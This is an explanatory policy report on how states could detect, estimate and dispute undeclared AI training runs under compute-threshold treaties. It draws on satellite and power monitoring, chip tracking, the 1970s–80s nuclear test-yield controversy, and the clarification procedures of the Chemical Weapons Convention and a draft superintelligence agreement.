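# Resolving disputes between states over whether a foreign AI model falls under a treaty

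## What the dispute is about and which rules exist today

Several groups of researchers have proposed treaties that would restrict the most powerful AI models. Most of these proposals set a threshold of training compute or measured capability, and the treaty's rules would apply to any model above it, called a covered model. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP (floating-point operations). Member states would also have to make declarations, which are formal reports to the treaty body on specified models, training runs or sites. No treaty of this kind is in force, so the procedures for settling disputes come from drafts and from older agreements on weapons and trade.

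Suppose two states, A and B, have joined such a treaty, and its threshold is 10^24 FLOP. Based on satellite pictures of a data centre and a former engineer's account, A believes that a company in B trained a model well above that threshold last spring. B has not declared any model. When A complains, B replies either that the model does not exist or that it falls below the threshold. In this report, A is the suspecting state and B is the suspected state. They are arguing about an undeclared model, meaning one that B has not reported, whether or not the treaty covers it.

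### Three questions in one accusation

If B denies that the model exists, the two governments disagree about whether a training run took place. The evidence is of the ordinary kind: chip purchases, electricity use, witnesses, and the weights themselves. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever has them can run it. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes and fits on a portable drive. Finding the weights would prove A right, but they are so easy to hide that a failed search proves very little. If the treaty bans only new training above the line, B may instead admit that the model exists and say that the company finished it before the treaty took effect.

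If B admits to the model and disputes its size, the quarrel is about a measurement. For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate training compute with a simple rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights, or parameters, and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. With 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, C is about 1.0 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly at the treaty's threshold. With 2.2 trillion tokens, C is 9.2 × 10^23 and the model falls outside the treaty, while with 2.6 trillion it is 1.09 × 10^24 and the treaty covers the model. Anyone who has the weights can count N, but the weights file does not record D, so that number has to come from the training logs, which B's company holds.

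A capability threshold is even harder to measure against. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, notes that changing the prompts can shift a system's test results significantly, and that nobody yet knows how to build evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. Results depend so much on elicitation (the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability) that A's testers and B's testers could report different scores in good faith. Righetti, a researcher cited in the review, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous skill is probably safe in that respect, while a model that passes may still be harmless in practice. Between rival states, the first claim is the less reliable of the two, because B gains if the model fails and may influence how hard the testers try.

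B may also accept A's evidence and A's number and still deny any breach. Suppose that the company spent 9 × 10^23 FLOP on the main training run and another 2 × 10^23 on post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a useful one. The total is 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, but the model is covered only if the treaty counts both stages. Scholefield and colleagues report that researchers disagree about whether a compute threshold should include post-training, or even the compute that a model uses once it is in service.

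Further inspection cannot answer that question. Somebody needs the authority to decide what the treaty means, and the decision will then apply to every member's models. A has to keep in mind that a broad reading that covers B's model now may later cover one of A's own.

Fact-finding establishes that the run took place and how large it was, while determination decides whether those facts breach the treaty. Arms-control treaties often give the two jobs to different people. A technical secretariat, the treaty body's permanent expert staff, inspects and reports. An executive council, the smaller body of member states that handles compliance between full conferences, then decides whether there was a breach. This division makes sense because engineers who have worked out a figure of 1.1 × 10^24 have no mandate to rule on a government's compliance, and diplomats shouldn't vote on how many tokens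 went into a training run.

Testing an AI model is hard to separate from deciding whether the treaty covers it. Under a capability threshold, whoever chooses the test and decides how much elicitation is enough strongly influences the outcome. Negotiators can specify the test in an annex before any state is accused, but it will quickly become outdated. Or they can leave the choice to the inspectors, who will then be accused of making law.

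### Where the line might lie

Researchers prefer compute thresholds mostly for practical reasons. More capable models tend to take more compute to train, and that compute comes from chips, which are physical objects with a concentrated supply chain. Researchers do not treat compute as a direct measure of danger. Scholefield and colleagues describe the threshold as an "initial filter" that picks out models for closer scrutiny, and they list researchers who want to add other criteria, such as the amount and quality of the training data. Most of these are harder to measure precisely than compute. PauseAI, a campaign group, would add models expected to outperform GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 flagship, but concedes that such a rule may be hard to enforce.

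The treaty proposals in the review set their first threshold anywhere from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold range. Domestic rules have set theirs at the top of that range or above it. The European Union's AI Act places general-purpose models above 10^25 FLOP in a special class for "systemic risk", and President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked, required reports on models above 10^26. Such rules bind companies but give one state no claim against another.

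The threshold would also change over time, because better algorithms let developers reach the same ability with less compute. Nearly everyone who proposes a threshold therefore also proposes revising it. One proposal has the member states review it at least once a year, and Heim and Koessler, who study compute rules, think revision might be necessary every couple of months. Each revision gives states another way to disagree about the text. For example, if the threshold drops while B's company is halfway through a training run, they could disagree about whether the old or the new threshold applies.

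### The rules that exist

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 European states, opened the first binding international treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The treaty, called the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, commits its parties to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It sets no compute or capability threshold. It enters into force about three months after five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

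Even if both states had ratified the convention, it would give A little help. Article 29, the dispute clause, requires parties that disagree about the convention's interpretation or application to seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means of their choice, including through the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all member states. It sets no deadline, provides for no inspectors, and gives nobody the power to decide the dispute. The convention also excludes national defence, lets parties exempt activities that protect national security, and mostly does not cover research on systems not yet available for use. A secret model in a government-backed laboratory could fall under any of those exceptions.

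The United States and China, the two countries that drafters of any such treaty mainly have in mind, have started talks but have not accepted any limits. During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for AI incidents. The White House said that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but the Chinese announcement used "artificial intelligence" (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue*, 2026). This difference is harmless in a press release, but lawyers would argue over it at length in a treaty with a threshold.

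As officials have described it, the incident channel would not cover A's complaint. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent presented it as a way for either government to warn the other quickly of a serious incident involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A government would not use it to disclose a model it had left undeclared. Two months after the agreement, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel, what would count as an incident or what either side should do after an alert. The same article cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical event for an attack.

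The dialogue comes somewhat closer to what A and B need. China's commerce ministry announced that the first session took place in September, during regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Ahead of the next round, due in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Common testing methods would not bind either government, but they would provide a shared way to measure a model, without which the two could not settle an argument over a capability threshold. EconoTimes noted that China's public summary of the agreement did not list testing as a subject.

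The publicly known results from November come from the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" and that they "didn't get into the definition" of minimum. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes these remarks second-hand from an NBC interview, so the wording may not be exact. Bessent described a more specific agreement in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report. He said neither country would launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer coordination on safety risks and for AI to remain under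 human control, but it mentions no agreement on military decisions.

The two governments' accounts of the meeting differ on what they agreed, and neither contains a limit on training or a duty to declare anything. American officials seem content with that. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warning that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

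### The draft agreement

Only researchers have written treaty texts with both a threshold and a procedure for disputes. The fullest published example is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025), a complete draft with commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is an American nonprofit whose staff believe that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with present methods.

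Scher and colleagues propose an agreement to stop the development of superintelligence until developers can build it safely, which they think may take decades. They want the agreement to be international because, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Much of the plan deals with verification, since the parties would not trust one another. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would mean forgoing useful AI, giving up the American lead and risking leaks of sensitive information through verification. They also say that the political will for it does not yet exist, and nothing that came out of Shenzhen suggests that it does.

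An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members and room for others later. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and verification. Scher and colleagues kept the council small so that few states would have to consent to rule changes. As a result, the two states most likely to oppose each other in a dispute would also judge it.

The draft has two thresholds rather than one:

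- Above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, nobody may train a model.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer needs approval and accepts monitoring. The lower figure is the Monitored Threshold.
- Below 10^22 FLOP, training is free of both.

Article IV, which contains these limits, separately bans any post-training run above 10^23 FLOP. The company in B that spent 2 × 10^23 FLOP on post-training would therefore break the rules, however its total compute is counted. A state must report a run in the middle band before it begins, with the training code and an estimate of the compute. If a state discovers a run above the limit on its territory, it must report the run and halt it.

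Because the agreement has two thresholds, B's claim that a model is "below the line" is a defence only if B says which line it means. An unreported model trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP breaks the ban on training, while one trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP breaks only the duty to report and seek approval, which is still a breach of the agreement. A would therefore not have to prove exactly how much compute the run used. It would have to show that the run took place and that it exceeded 10^22 FLOP, and the second part is easy for any model near the frontier.

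A could also invoke the draft's chip rule, which forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100s, or other chips of equal power, outside monitored facilities. The H100 was Nvidia's standard AI chip in 2023 and 2024, and 16 of them cost about half a million dollars in 2025. If each performs about 10^15 operations a second and the developer gets half of that in practice, the largest cluster allowed outside monitored facilities needs about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. A developer who wanted to get there faster would have to break the chip rule as well, and chips are easier to find and count than weights. But the same cluster would pass 10^22 FLOP in about two weeks, so the chip rule offers far less protection at the lower threshold.

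These limits are very low. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24. The draft would have banned training either one, though neither was the strongest model of its day. The agreement would therefore nearly halt frontier development. It also restricts research into better algorithms, because they reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability and so weaken any compute threshold. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that this compute falls threefold each year. A model that took 10^24 FLOP to train in one year would then take about 1.1 × 10^23 two years later, so B could stay under the threshold and still train a model that the threshold was meant to prevent.

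Many people who would welcome some international rules on AI would reject a halt that might last for decades. They can still use the draft's dispute procedure, because its deadlines for answering a query, council vote, inspections and sanctions do not depend on where the compute threshold is set. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, A would still have to question B, and somebody would still have to measure the model and interpret the text, but there would be fewer possible suspects. On the same assumptions about chips, a run of 10^24 FLOP takes a thousand H100s a little over three weeks, which a mid-sized company could arrange, while a run of 10^26 FLOP in the same time takes a hundred thousand.

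## How a state comes to suspect an undeclared model

A hundred thousand H100s draw about 100 megawatts of electricity and turn nearly all of it into heat, so B would struggle to hide a data centre of that size from A's satellites. Arms-control treaties use the term "national technical means" for satellites, signals intelligence and other ways a state can monitor another from outside. A can use them without B's permission. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, says these methods can show a state the broad outline of another's investment in chips and power, but cannot reliably show what the chips compute.

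### Satellites and power

Analysts recognise an AI data centre by the cooling equipment around it or on its roof, the rows of backup generators and the electrical substation nearby. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how the institute, which tracks AI hardware, estimates the number of chips inside. Its researchers count and measure the fans to estimate how much heat the cooling equipment can remove, use that to estimate the power the computers draw, and divide by the power per chip. They often don't know which chips are inside, so they guess from what the owner was buying a few months earlier.

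Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses satellite pictures to estimate a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. The analysts took the coloured traces left by spinning fans as a sign that buildings were running, and in one case relied partly on the cars parked outside. That is enough hardware for a very large training run, but the pictures don't show whether the chips are training a model or answering users' questions. They don't always show whose chips they are, either. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* names ByteDance only as the possible owner and user of the chips at another campus in the region, which has the equivalent of 123,000 H100s.

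Smaller sites are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines the size below which each detection method stops working. In one sample, a satellite-image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100s, and missed all four smaller ones. A site with 1,000 H100s has the same sort of chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out a hidden site with even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if B took trouble to conceal it.

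How much this matters depends on the compute limit. A thousand H100s running at 40% of their peak speed can perform about 3 × 10^24 operations in 90 days. That is three times the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues, and A would probably never notice the building that houses them. If the limit were 3 × 10^26, B would need about a hundred times as many chips to exceed it in the same time, and A would have a fair chance of noticing.

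Electricity records provide only limited evidence. A constant load of 10 megawatts stands out to the utility, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines have one too, and A needs the utility's cooperation to see the records. A meter on the site's own power cable would be far more informative. Training alternates between heavy computation and communication among the chips about once a second, which gives the power draw a rhythm that ordinary use of a model lacks. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector for that rhythm. In simulations, it caught at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An operator could hide a run in most five-minute windows by varying the work in each step, but the detector still caught at least 87% of such runs over a day. In small experiments, this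 disguise also made training need roughly twice as much compute, or more.

All the power data came from a simulated data centre, and other loads with a similar cycle also set off the detector. The larger obstacle for state A is that someone has to attach the meter, so the method works only at sites that state B has already opened to monitoring. Even there, A would learn that a training run took place but not which model it produced.

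### Chip purchases

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres. Developers are learning to spread one training run over many inconspicuous sites, whereas only a few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further work to trace many of the rest, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for, ten times as many as a training run on 100,000 chips would need.

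A chip purchase shows what a company could do. According to TechNode (2026), people familiar with the plan told reporters that DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei accelerators at a new data centre in Inner Mongolia. They said DeepSeek wants the chips for inference, meaning running finished models for users, and has no current plans to train on them. An analyst who knew only the size of the order might think DeepSeek was preparing for an enormous training run. Even if the reported plan is accurate, DeepSeek could change its mind after the chips arrive.

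### Insiders and intelligence

To connect a particular run with a model, A will usually need a person or a document from inside the company. Large projects have many potential sources. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini. Those lists probably leave out builders and maintenance staff who might also notice something. A treaty could help by letting employees see part of what their employer has declared, and by giving them regular private meetings with inspectors and rewards for true reports.

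Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes almost ready for use, since they need no new technology, but are unsure how well they would work against a determined state. B could restrict the secret project to a few vetted people and watch them closely. The group may also shrink as AI does more of the engineering.

Intelligence agencies can recruit an informant, intercept messages or break into the company's network. The best evidence they could get is the training log, which identifies the model and records the number of tokens used to train it. Most of what A receives will be less complete or less reliable. An engineer who prepared the training text may not know how many chips the run used, and an informant may have a grudge against the company or work for B.

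A can at least check a story against what it knows from other sources. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* does this publicly with a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder discusses the company's computing infrastructure and model training. It compares the claims in the transcript with technical papers and supply-chain data, and examines what DeepSeek could realistically do with the compute it reportedly has. An intelligence service would check a defector's account in much the same way. If he describes 100,000 chips in a building that the service estimates can cool only 30,000, either the account or the estimate is wrong.

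### The model itself

Sometimes B's company releases the model, or somebody leaks it. A's testers can then establish that it is very capable, but not that training it took more compute than the treaty allows. Algorithms improve so fast that a new model may have needed far less compute than an older one of equal ability. Companies can also train a model on a stronger model's answers, which transfers some of the ability with a fraction of the compute. The stronger model might belong to a company in A.

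If A has leaked weights, it can count the parameters and use the 6 × N × D rule to work out how many training tokens the model would need to exceed 3 × 10^26 FLOP. A model with 500 billion parameters would need more than 100 trillion. A would then look for signs that the company had collected that much text.

Suppose that A saw a data centre running hot all spring and that B's company released a remarkable model in July. The timing suggests that the company trained the model in that data centre, but it may have trained the model on rented chips in a third country while the data centre served customers, or used the data centre to train something else that it has not released.

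### Estimating the compute

When A has only outside evidence of a run, it estimates the training compute from the hardware:

C = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. Take a limit of 3 × 10^26 FLOP, which lies within the range of outright bans that Koopmanschap and Barten found in treaty proposals, from 10^24 to 10^27. A's best guess is that 100,000 chips ran for 90 days, but it can't exclude somewhat lower or higher figures:

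| | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 70,000 | 100,000 | 130,000 |
| Operations per second per chip | 10^15 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| Utilisation | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Days | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 1.1 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^26 | 6.7 × 10^26 |

The best guess is just over the limit, and the high figure is six times the low one. These two extremes overstate the uncertainty, since each requires all three guesses to be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the range shrinks to roughly 1.7 to 4.9 × 10^26, which still includes the limit. This estimate justifies A in asking B a question, but it isn't enough to fairly find B in breach.

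The table leaves out another source of error, the precision of the numbers used in training, which sharper satellite pictures would not reveal. Chips work faster with less precise numbers, and 10^15 operations a second is about the rate of an H100 using 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI counts 8-bit operations, at twice that rate, because it believes that most frontier training runs now use them. For a 90-day run at 40% utilisation on the Huawei campus, counting 8-bit instead of 16-bit operations raises the total from 2.5 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^26, from under the limit to well over it.

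A could also get the dates wrong. Epoch AI's estimate for the campus doubled between May and August 2026, as another building came into use, so a run starting in May had far fewer chips available than one starting in August.

Published estimates have stated errors of about this size, even though the sites' owners mostly weren't hiding them. Epoch AI expects its estimate of the power a site's computing equipment draws to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100,000 chips, that means a range of 71,000 to 140,000, which is slightly wider than the range in the table and reflects error in only one of the formula's quantities. The cooling equipment's true capacity could in principle differ from the cooling model's prediction by a factor of two, although Epoch AI has not seen errors that large in practice. It did once mistake the type of cooling at a Microsoft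 site in Wisconsin and got an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, which was impossible for a building of that size.

Published figures for actual models are rougher. Scher and colleagues give no error range for their DeepSeek-R1 figure, and say that confident estimates exist for only some models because companies publish too little. State A would have to estimate an undeclared model from less information than is available for R1, whose weights DeepSeek released.

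### The 150-kiloton dispute

The United States and the Soviet Union argued for more than a decade about a remote measurement close to a treaty limit. In July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Van der Vink and Paine, whose *The Politics of Verification* (1993) is the fullest account, think the Americans chose the number mainly because it would barely disturb their own weapons programme. The limit took effect in 1976, and both governments said throughout that they were observing it, although the Senate did not consent to ratification until 1990.

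American analysts had no access to the Soviet test sites. They measured the seismic waves from each explosion at stations around the world, averaged the readings into a magnitude M, and converted this into a yield of q kilotons:

M = a + b × log q + bias correction

The constants a and b came from American tests in Nevada and French ones in the Sahara. The correction was needed because hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a seismic wave, while the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan passes it on. The same bomb therefore produces a larger signal in Kazakhstan. The Americans had known about this problem since 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton bomb in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

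There was also random error, which officials described as a factor of two. If the Soviets tested a device of exactly 150 kilotons, 95% of the estimates of its yield would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. The Nixon and Ford administrations accepted this. They expected to notice if the Soviets kept testing above the limit, and thought that one oversized test would bring little military advantage. The two sides had agreed to tolerate one or two slight, unintended breaches a year.

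Almost as soon as the limit took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began to report Soviet tests well above it. The Carter administration protested privately, and Moscow rejected the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a correction for geology, but it recommended only about half of what the seismic data suggested. The panel wanted to avoid underestimating Soviet tests, which made legal tests more likely to look illegal. Because magnitude is a logarithmic scale, half the correction reduces the factor of overestimation only to its square root. If the geology made explosions look twice as large, for example, a legal test of 150 kilotons would still have come out at about 210.

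From 1981 to 1990 the US government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* (1984), published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, treated the violations as established. *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) attributed the accusations to a failure to account for the geology, and Van der Vink and Paine agree. With the best estimate of the correction for geology, a few Soviet tests still came out above 150 kilotons, but no more than random scatter would produce if every test had been legal.

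Some officials treated uncertainty as evidence of cheating. In 1988 the director of the US arms control agency told Congress that the United States could not verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt, adding, "That is why we say that it is likely the Soviets are violating". This reasoning is wrong because a state can't plan to cheat within a random error when it doesn't know which way the error will fall. A 300-kiloton test had less than one chance in 40 of being measured at 150 kilotons or less, and the same chance of being measured at more than 600.

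Van der Vink and Paine believe that officials exaggerated the uncertainty to delay a complete test ban. They were not neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that was running its own seismic stations in the Soviet Union. But the case for the geological correction doesn't depend on anyone's motives, and the Air Force's own panel had accepted it.

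In August and September 1988 the two countries held a Joint Verification Experiment. Each exploded a bomb at its own test site while specialists from the other took measurements there. The Americans estimated the yield with a method called CORRTEX, in which they lowered a cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb and timed how fast the shock wave crushed it. Distant seismic stations recorded the same explosions, so analysts could now compare seismic signals with a yield measured on site. The governments had also exchanged the yields of several past tests that summer.

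For the American test in Nevada, CORRTEX, which Washington had promoted as the more accurate method, reportedly gave a yield of 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. Soviet seismic stations, which American officials had called unreliable, gave 140, within the limit. The State Department announced that the test had complied with the treaty. It very probably had, since CORRTEX had an error of about 30%, but Washington had made less allowance for error when judging Soviet tests.

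In February 1990 the Bush administration dropped the phrase "likely violation" from its annual report. Ratification followed in December, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits to the success of the experiments. The new protocol let each side combine its national technical means with exchanged data, seismic monitoring and measurements at the test site.

### A joint calibration run

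A could easily repeat the Nevada mistake by assuming that a company in B using Huawei chips achieves the same utilisation as A's own companies do on Nvidia chips. If A assumes 40% utilisation and the company only manages 25%, A would estimate a legal run of 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP at 3.1 × 10^26.

The remedy would be a training run whose size both governments know. They would agree on the code, the number of parameters and a quantity of public text, so that neither gives away a secret and anyone can calculate the total computation. B would carry out the run in one of its own data centres, because A has to learn to judge B's chips and cooling. A's specialists would count the chips, check the number format and time the run on site, while A's analysts at home made their usual estimate from satellite pictures. The ratio of the estimate to the true figure is the correction for that kind of site. A would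 then host a run for B in the same way.

Such a run would also supply the real power measurements that Kimpson and colleagues had to simulate. Baker and colleagues list a closely related problem as unsolved: predicting the best utilisation an operator could reach with a given training job and cluster, and the power pattern that would result. They recommend pilot programmes, which could begin as voluntary projects with companies before any treaty exists.

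B might cheat by deliberately running the job inefficiently. If it shows A 25% utilisation but can reach 50%, all of A's later estimates will be half what they should be. In 1988, each side protected itself by bringing its own instruments. A could likewise buy some of B's chips and test how fast they can run in a secure building of its own, which Baker and colleagues suggest for a similar purpose.

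A calibration would also go out of date. The rock under Kazakhstan stays the same, but chip designs change every year or two and engineers keep improving utilisation on older chips, so the governments would have to repeat the run for each major type of chip and cooling system. The draft by Scher and colleagues would have to exempt these runs, because 10,000 H100s working for a week at 40% utilisation perform 2.4 × 10^24 operations, more than the draft allows anyone.

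Independent methods of estimation would reduce the random part of the error. If Z methods each have an uncertainty factor of K, averaging them gives a combined factor of

F = e^(ln K / √Z)

so three methods that are each good to a factor of two are together good to about 1.5. A could combine the cooling equipment, the chip purchases and an insider's figures in this way, provided that they don't all rest on the same guess about the type of chip.

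If all this brought A's error down to a factor of 1.3, the figure the Americans claimed for CORRTEX, an estimate would have to exceed 3.9 × 10^26 before its whole range lay above the limit of 3 × 10^26. With a factor of two, it would have to exceed 6 × 10^26. In either case, remote measurement would not show that a company had gone slightly over the limit.

The treaty's founders could tolerate that in 1974 because a single large test was of little use and they could look for a pattern across many tests. B may need only one training run to produce a model that it can keep and copy.

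### Evidence that A keeps back

A may have much better evidence than an estimate and refuse to show it. If an engineer gave A the training log and A quoted the number of tokens, B would know that somebody with access to the log had leaked it. OpenAI named 85 core contributors to GPT-4. A secret project might have fewer, and B's security service could question every one of them. If A got the number by breaking into the company's network, quoting it would lead B to find the breach and close it. Even a very sharp satellite picture would reveal what A's satellites can see, and B would put a roof over the cooling equipment at its next data centre. A may also use the same sources to watch B's missiles, so it could lose more by revealing them than it would gain in a dispute over one model.

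Other member states then have to take A's word. Baker and colleagues note that third parties find intelligence hard to verify, though states with weak intelligence services might rely on a stronger state whose interests they share. International inspectors also depend on tips from national agencies, which have often alerted the International Atomic Energy Agency to nuclear violations. But a government that distrusts A can't tell whether A has secret proof or is bluffing.

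In the test-ban dispute, the United States kept the constants in its yield formula classified. It also refused to publish the yields that Moscow had given it, although the Soviets had reportedly agreed to publication. A lawsuit to release them ended without success when the Soviet Union dissolved. Washington was protecting data rather than an informant, but independent seismologists still had to assess its accusations without figures that both governments had.

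A can use the secret evidence to decide where to look, and then build a case from material that anyone may see, such as commercial satellite pictures, building permits and chip sales. Other governments could check much of this material themselves, but not all of it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that one well-known commercial model of data centres is available only to paying clients, and that Epoch AI's published method does not explain in detail how to read the pictures. The case would justify questioning B, and perhaps requesting an inspection if the treaty's requirements for one are modest. It would show that B had the chips, the power and the time, but probably would not connect them with a particular model, because A learned of that connection from the engineer.

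## Requests for clarification between the two states

A's evidence justifies a question, and the usual first step in arms control is to ask it formally. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has the most detailed rules for doing so. Its members run the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, which has an executive council and a technical secretariat. Scher and colleagues borrowed from the convention's rules for the dispute procedure in their draft AI agreement.

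### Article IX

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention first requires member states to consult and cooperate on any matter concerning the convention's purpose or application. Under paragraph 2, a state that doubts another's compliance can ask it in writing for clarification. The other state must reply as soon as possible, and within 10 days at the latest. The reply must contain enough information to answer the doubt, "along with an explanation of how the information provided resolves the matter".

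Members "should, whenever possible" ask each other for clarification first. But a member may request a challenge inspection, which is an on-site inspection at short notice, even if it has not asked the other state for clarification.

A can also involve the executive council. Under paragraph 3 it asks the council to help clarify a situation, and the council must share any relevant information it holds. Under paragraph 4 the council puts the question to B on A's behalf:

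1. The council forwards A's request to B, through the OPCW's director-general, within 24 hours.
2. B has 10 days from receipt to send its clarification to the council.
3. The council passes the clarification to A within 24 hours.
4. If A finds it inadequate, A can have the council ask B for more.
5. For this second round, the council may have the director-general set up a group of experts to examine all the available data and write a factual report.
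6. If A is still dissatisfied, it can request a special session of the council.

The first three steps take 12 days at most. The others have no deadlines, but A may request a special session of all member states if 60 days pass without a resolution.

The council decides whether to appoint experts, who come from the secretariat or, if it has nobody suitable, from elsewhere. They could be very useful in a dispute over a training run, since engineers who have trained large models can often tell whether a log is plausible. But paragraph 4 gives them no right to enter buildings or demand files, so they depend on what others hand over.

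### Five days instead of ten

The draft AI agreement follows the same outline with less time and less detail:

| | Chemical Weapons Convention | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the request | B alone, or the council | B, the director-general and the council |
| Time to acknowledge it | No separate limit | 36 hours |
| Time to clarify | 10 days | 5 days |
| Duty to explain how the answer resolves the matter | Yes, in a direct exchange | None |
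| Technical help | Group of experts, if the council wants one | Documents and closed sessions from the technical body, if the council wants them |
| Limit on the whole exchange | 60 days, then A may call for a special session of all members | None |

Scher and colleagues chose five days because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even that may be too long. They also hope a fast procedure will persuade governments to wait for a ruling before acting alone. This matters because their draft lets members sabotage or even bomb a forbidden AI project as a last resort.

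The shorter deadline does little to prevent copying. A 140-gigabyte model crosses a 10-gigabit connection in about two minutes, so B could move the weights and wipe the originals well before either deadline. A shorter deadline helps more if the model is still being trained. A thousand H100s at 40% utilisation perform 3.5 × 10^23 operations in 10 days, about a third of the draft's limit of 10^24, and half as many in five days. With 100,000 H100s, however, the company would pass the limit in seven hours.

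Five days may also be too short for an honest government, which might first hear of the run from A's letter. It would have to identify the company, obtain the logs and find someone to interpret them. This is feasible if the treaty requires developers to keep the records ready in a standard form. Without such a rule, B may send a rushed reply with little detail on the fifth day, and A may wrongly conclude that B is being evasive.

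The draft sends every complaint straight to the council, which also removes the private stage in which B could correct a mistake before other governments knew about it. The convention's duty to explain would be worth restoring too, since it has no drawbacks and makes an evasive answer easier to recognise.

### What B would have to send

Suppose A's best guess is still 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP, just over a limit of 3 × 10^26. B replies that the company trained a model with 400 billion parameters on 60 trillion tokens. The 6 × N × D rule then gives about 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP, less than half the limit.

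A can check this answer without visiting the site. At the 40% utilisation that A assumed, 100,000 chips would finish such a run in about 42 days, but A's satellite data showed the site running hot for 90 days. In the other 48 days, the same chips could have performed another 1.7 × 10^26 operations, enough to put the model over the limit if the company kept training it. B therefore needs to send chip-use records for the whole period as well as the log of the declared run. If B explains the gap by saying that the company achieved only about 19% utilisation, A can compare that figure with what it learned from a calibration run.

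The log is harder to check. It should give the number of tokens, the dates, the chips used, the progress of training and any post-training. A can check whether these figures agree with one another and with its own pictures of the site, but not whether the log is complete or belongs to the model in question. A company able to train a frontier model could also write a convincing false log. If the chips were in a monitored facility, the technical body could compare B's records with its own from cameras, devices on the chips and resident inspectors. It would have no such records for a site that B never declared.

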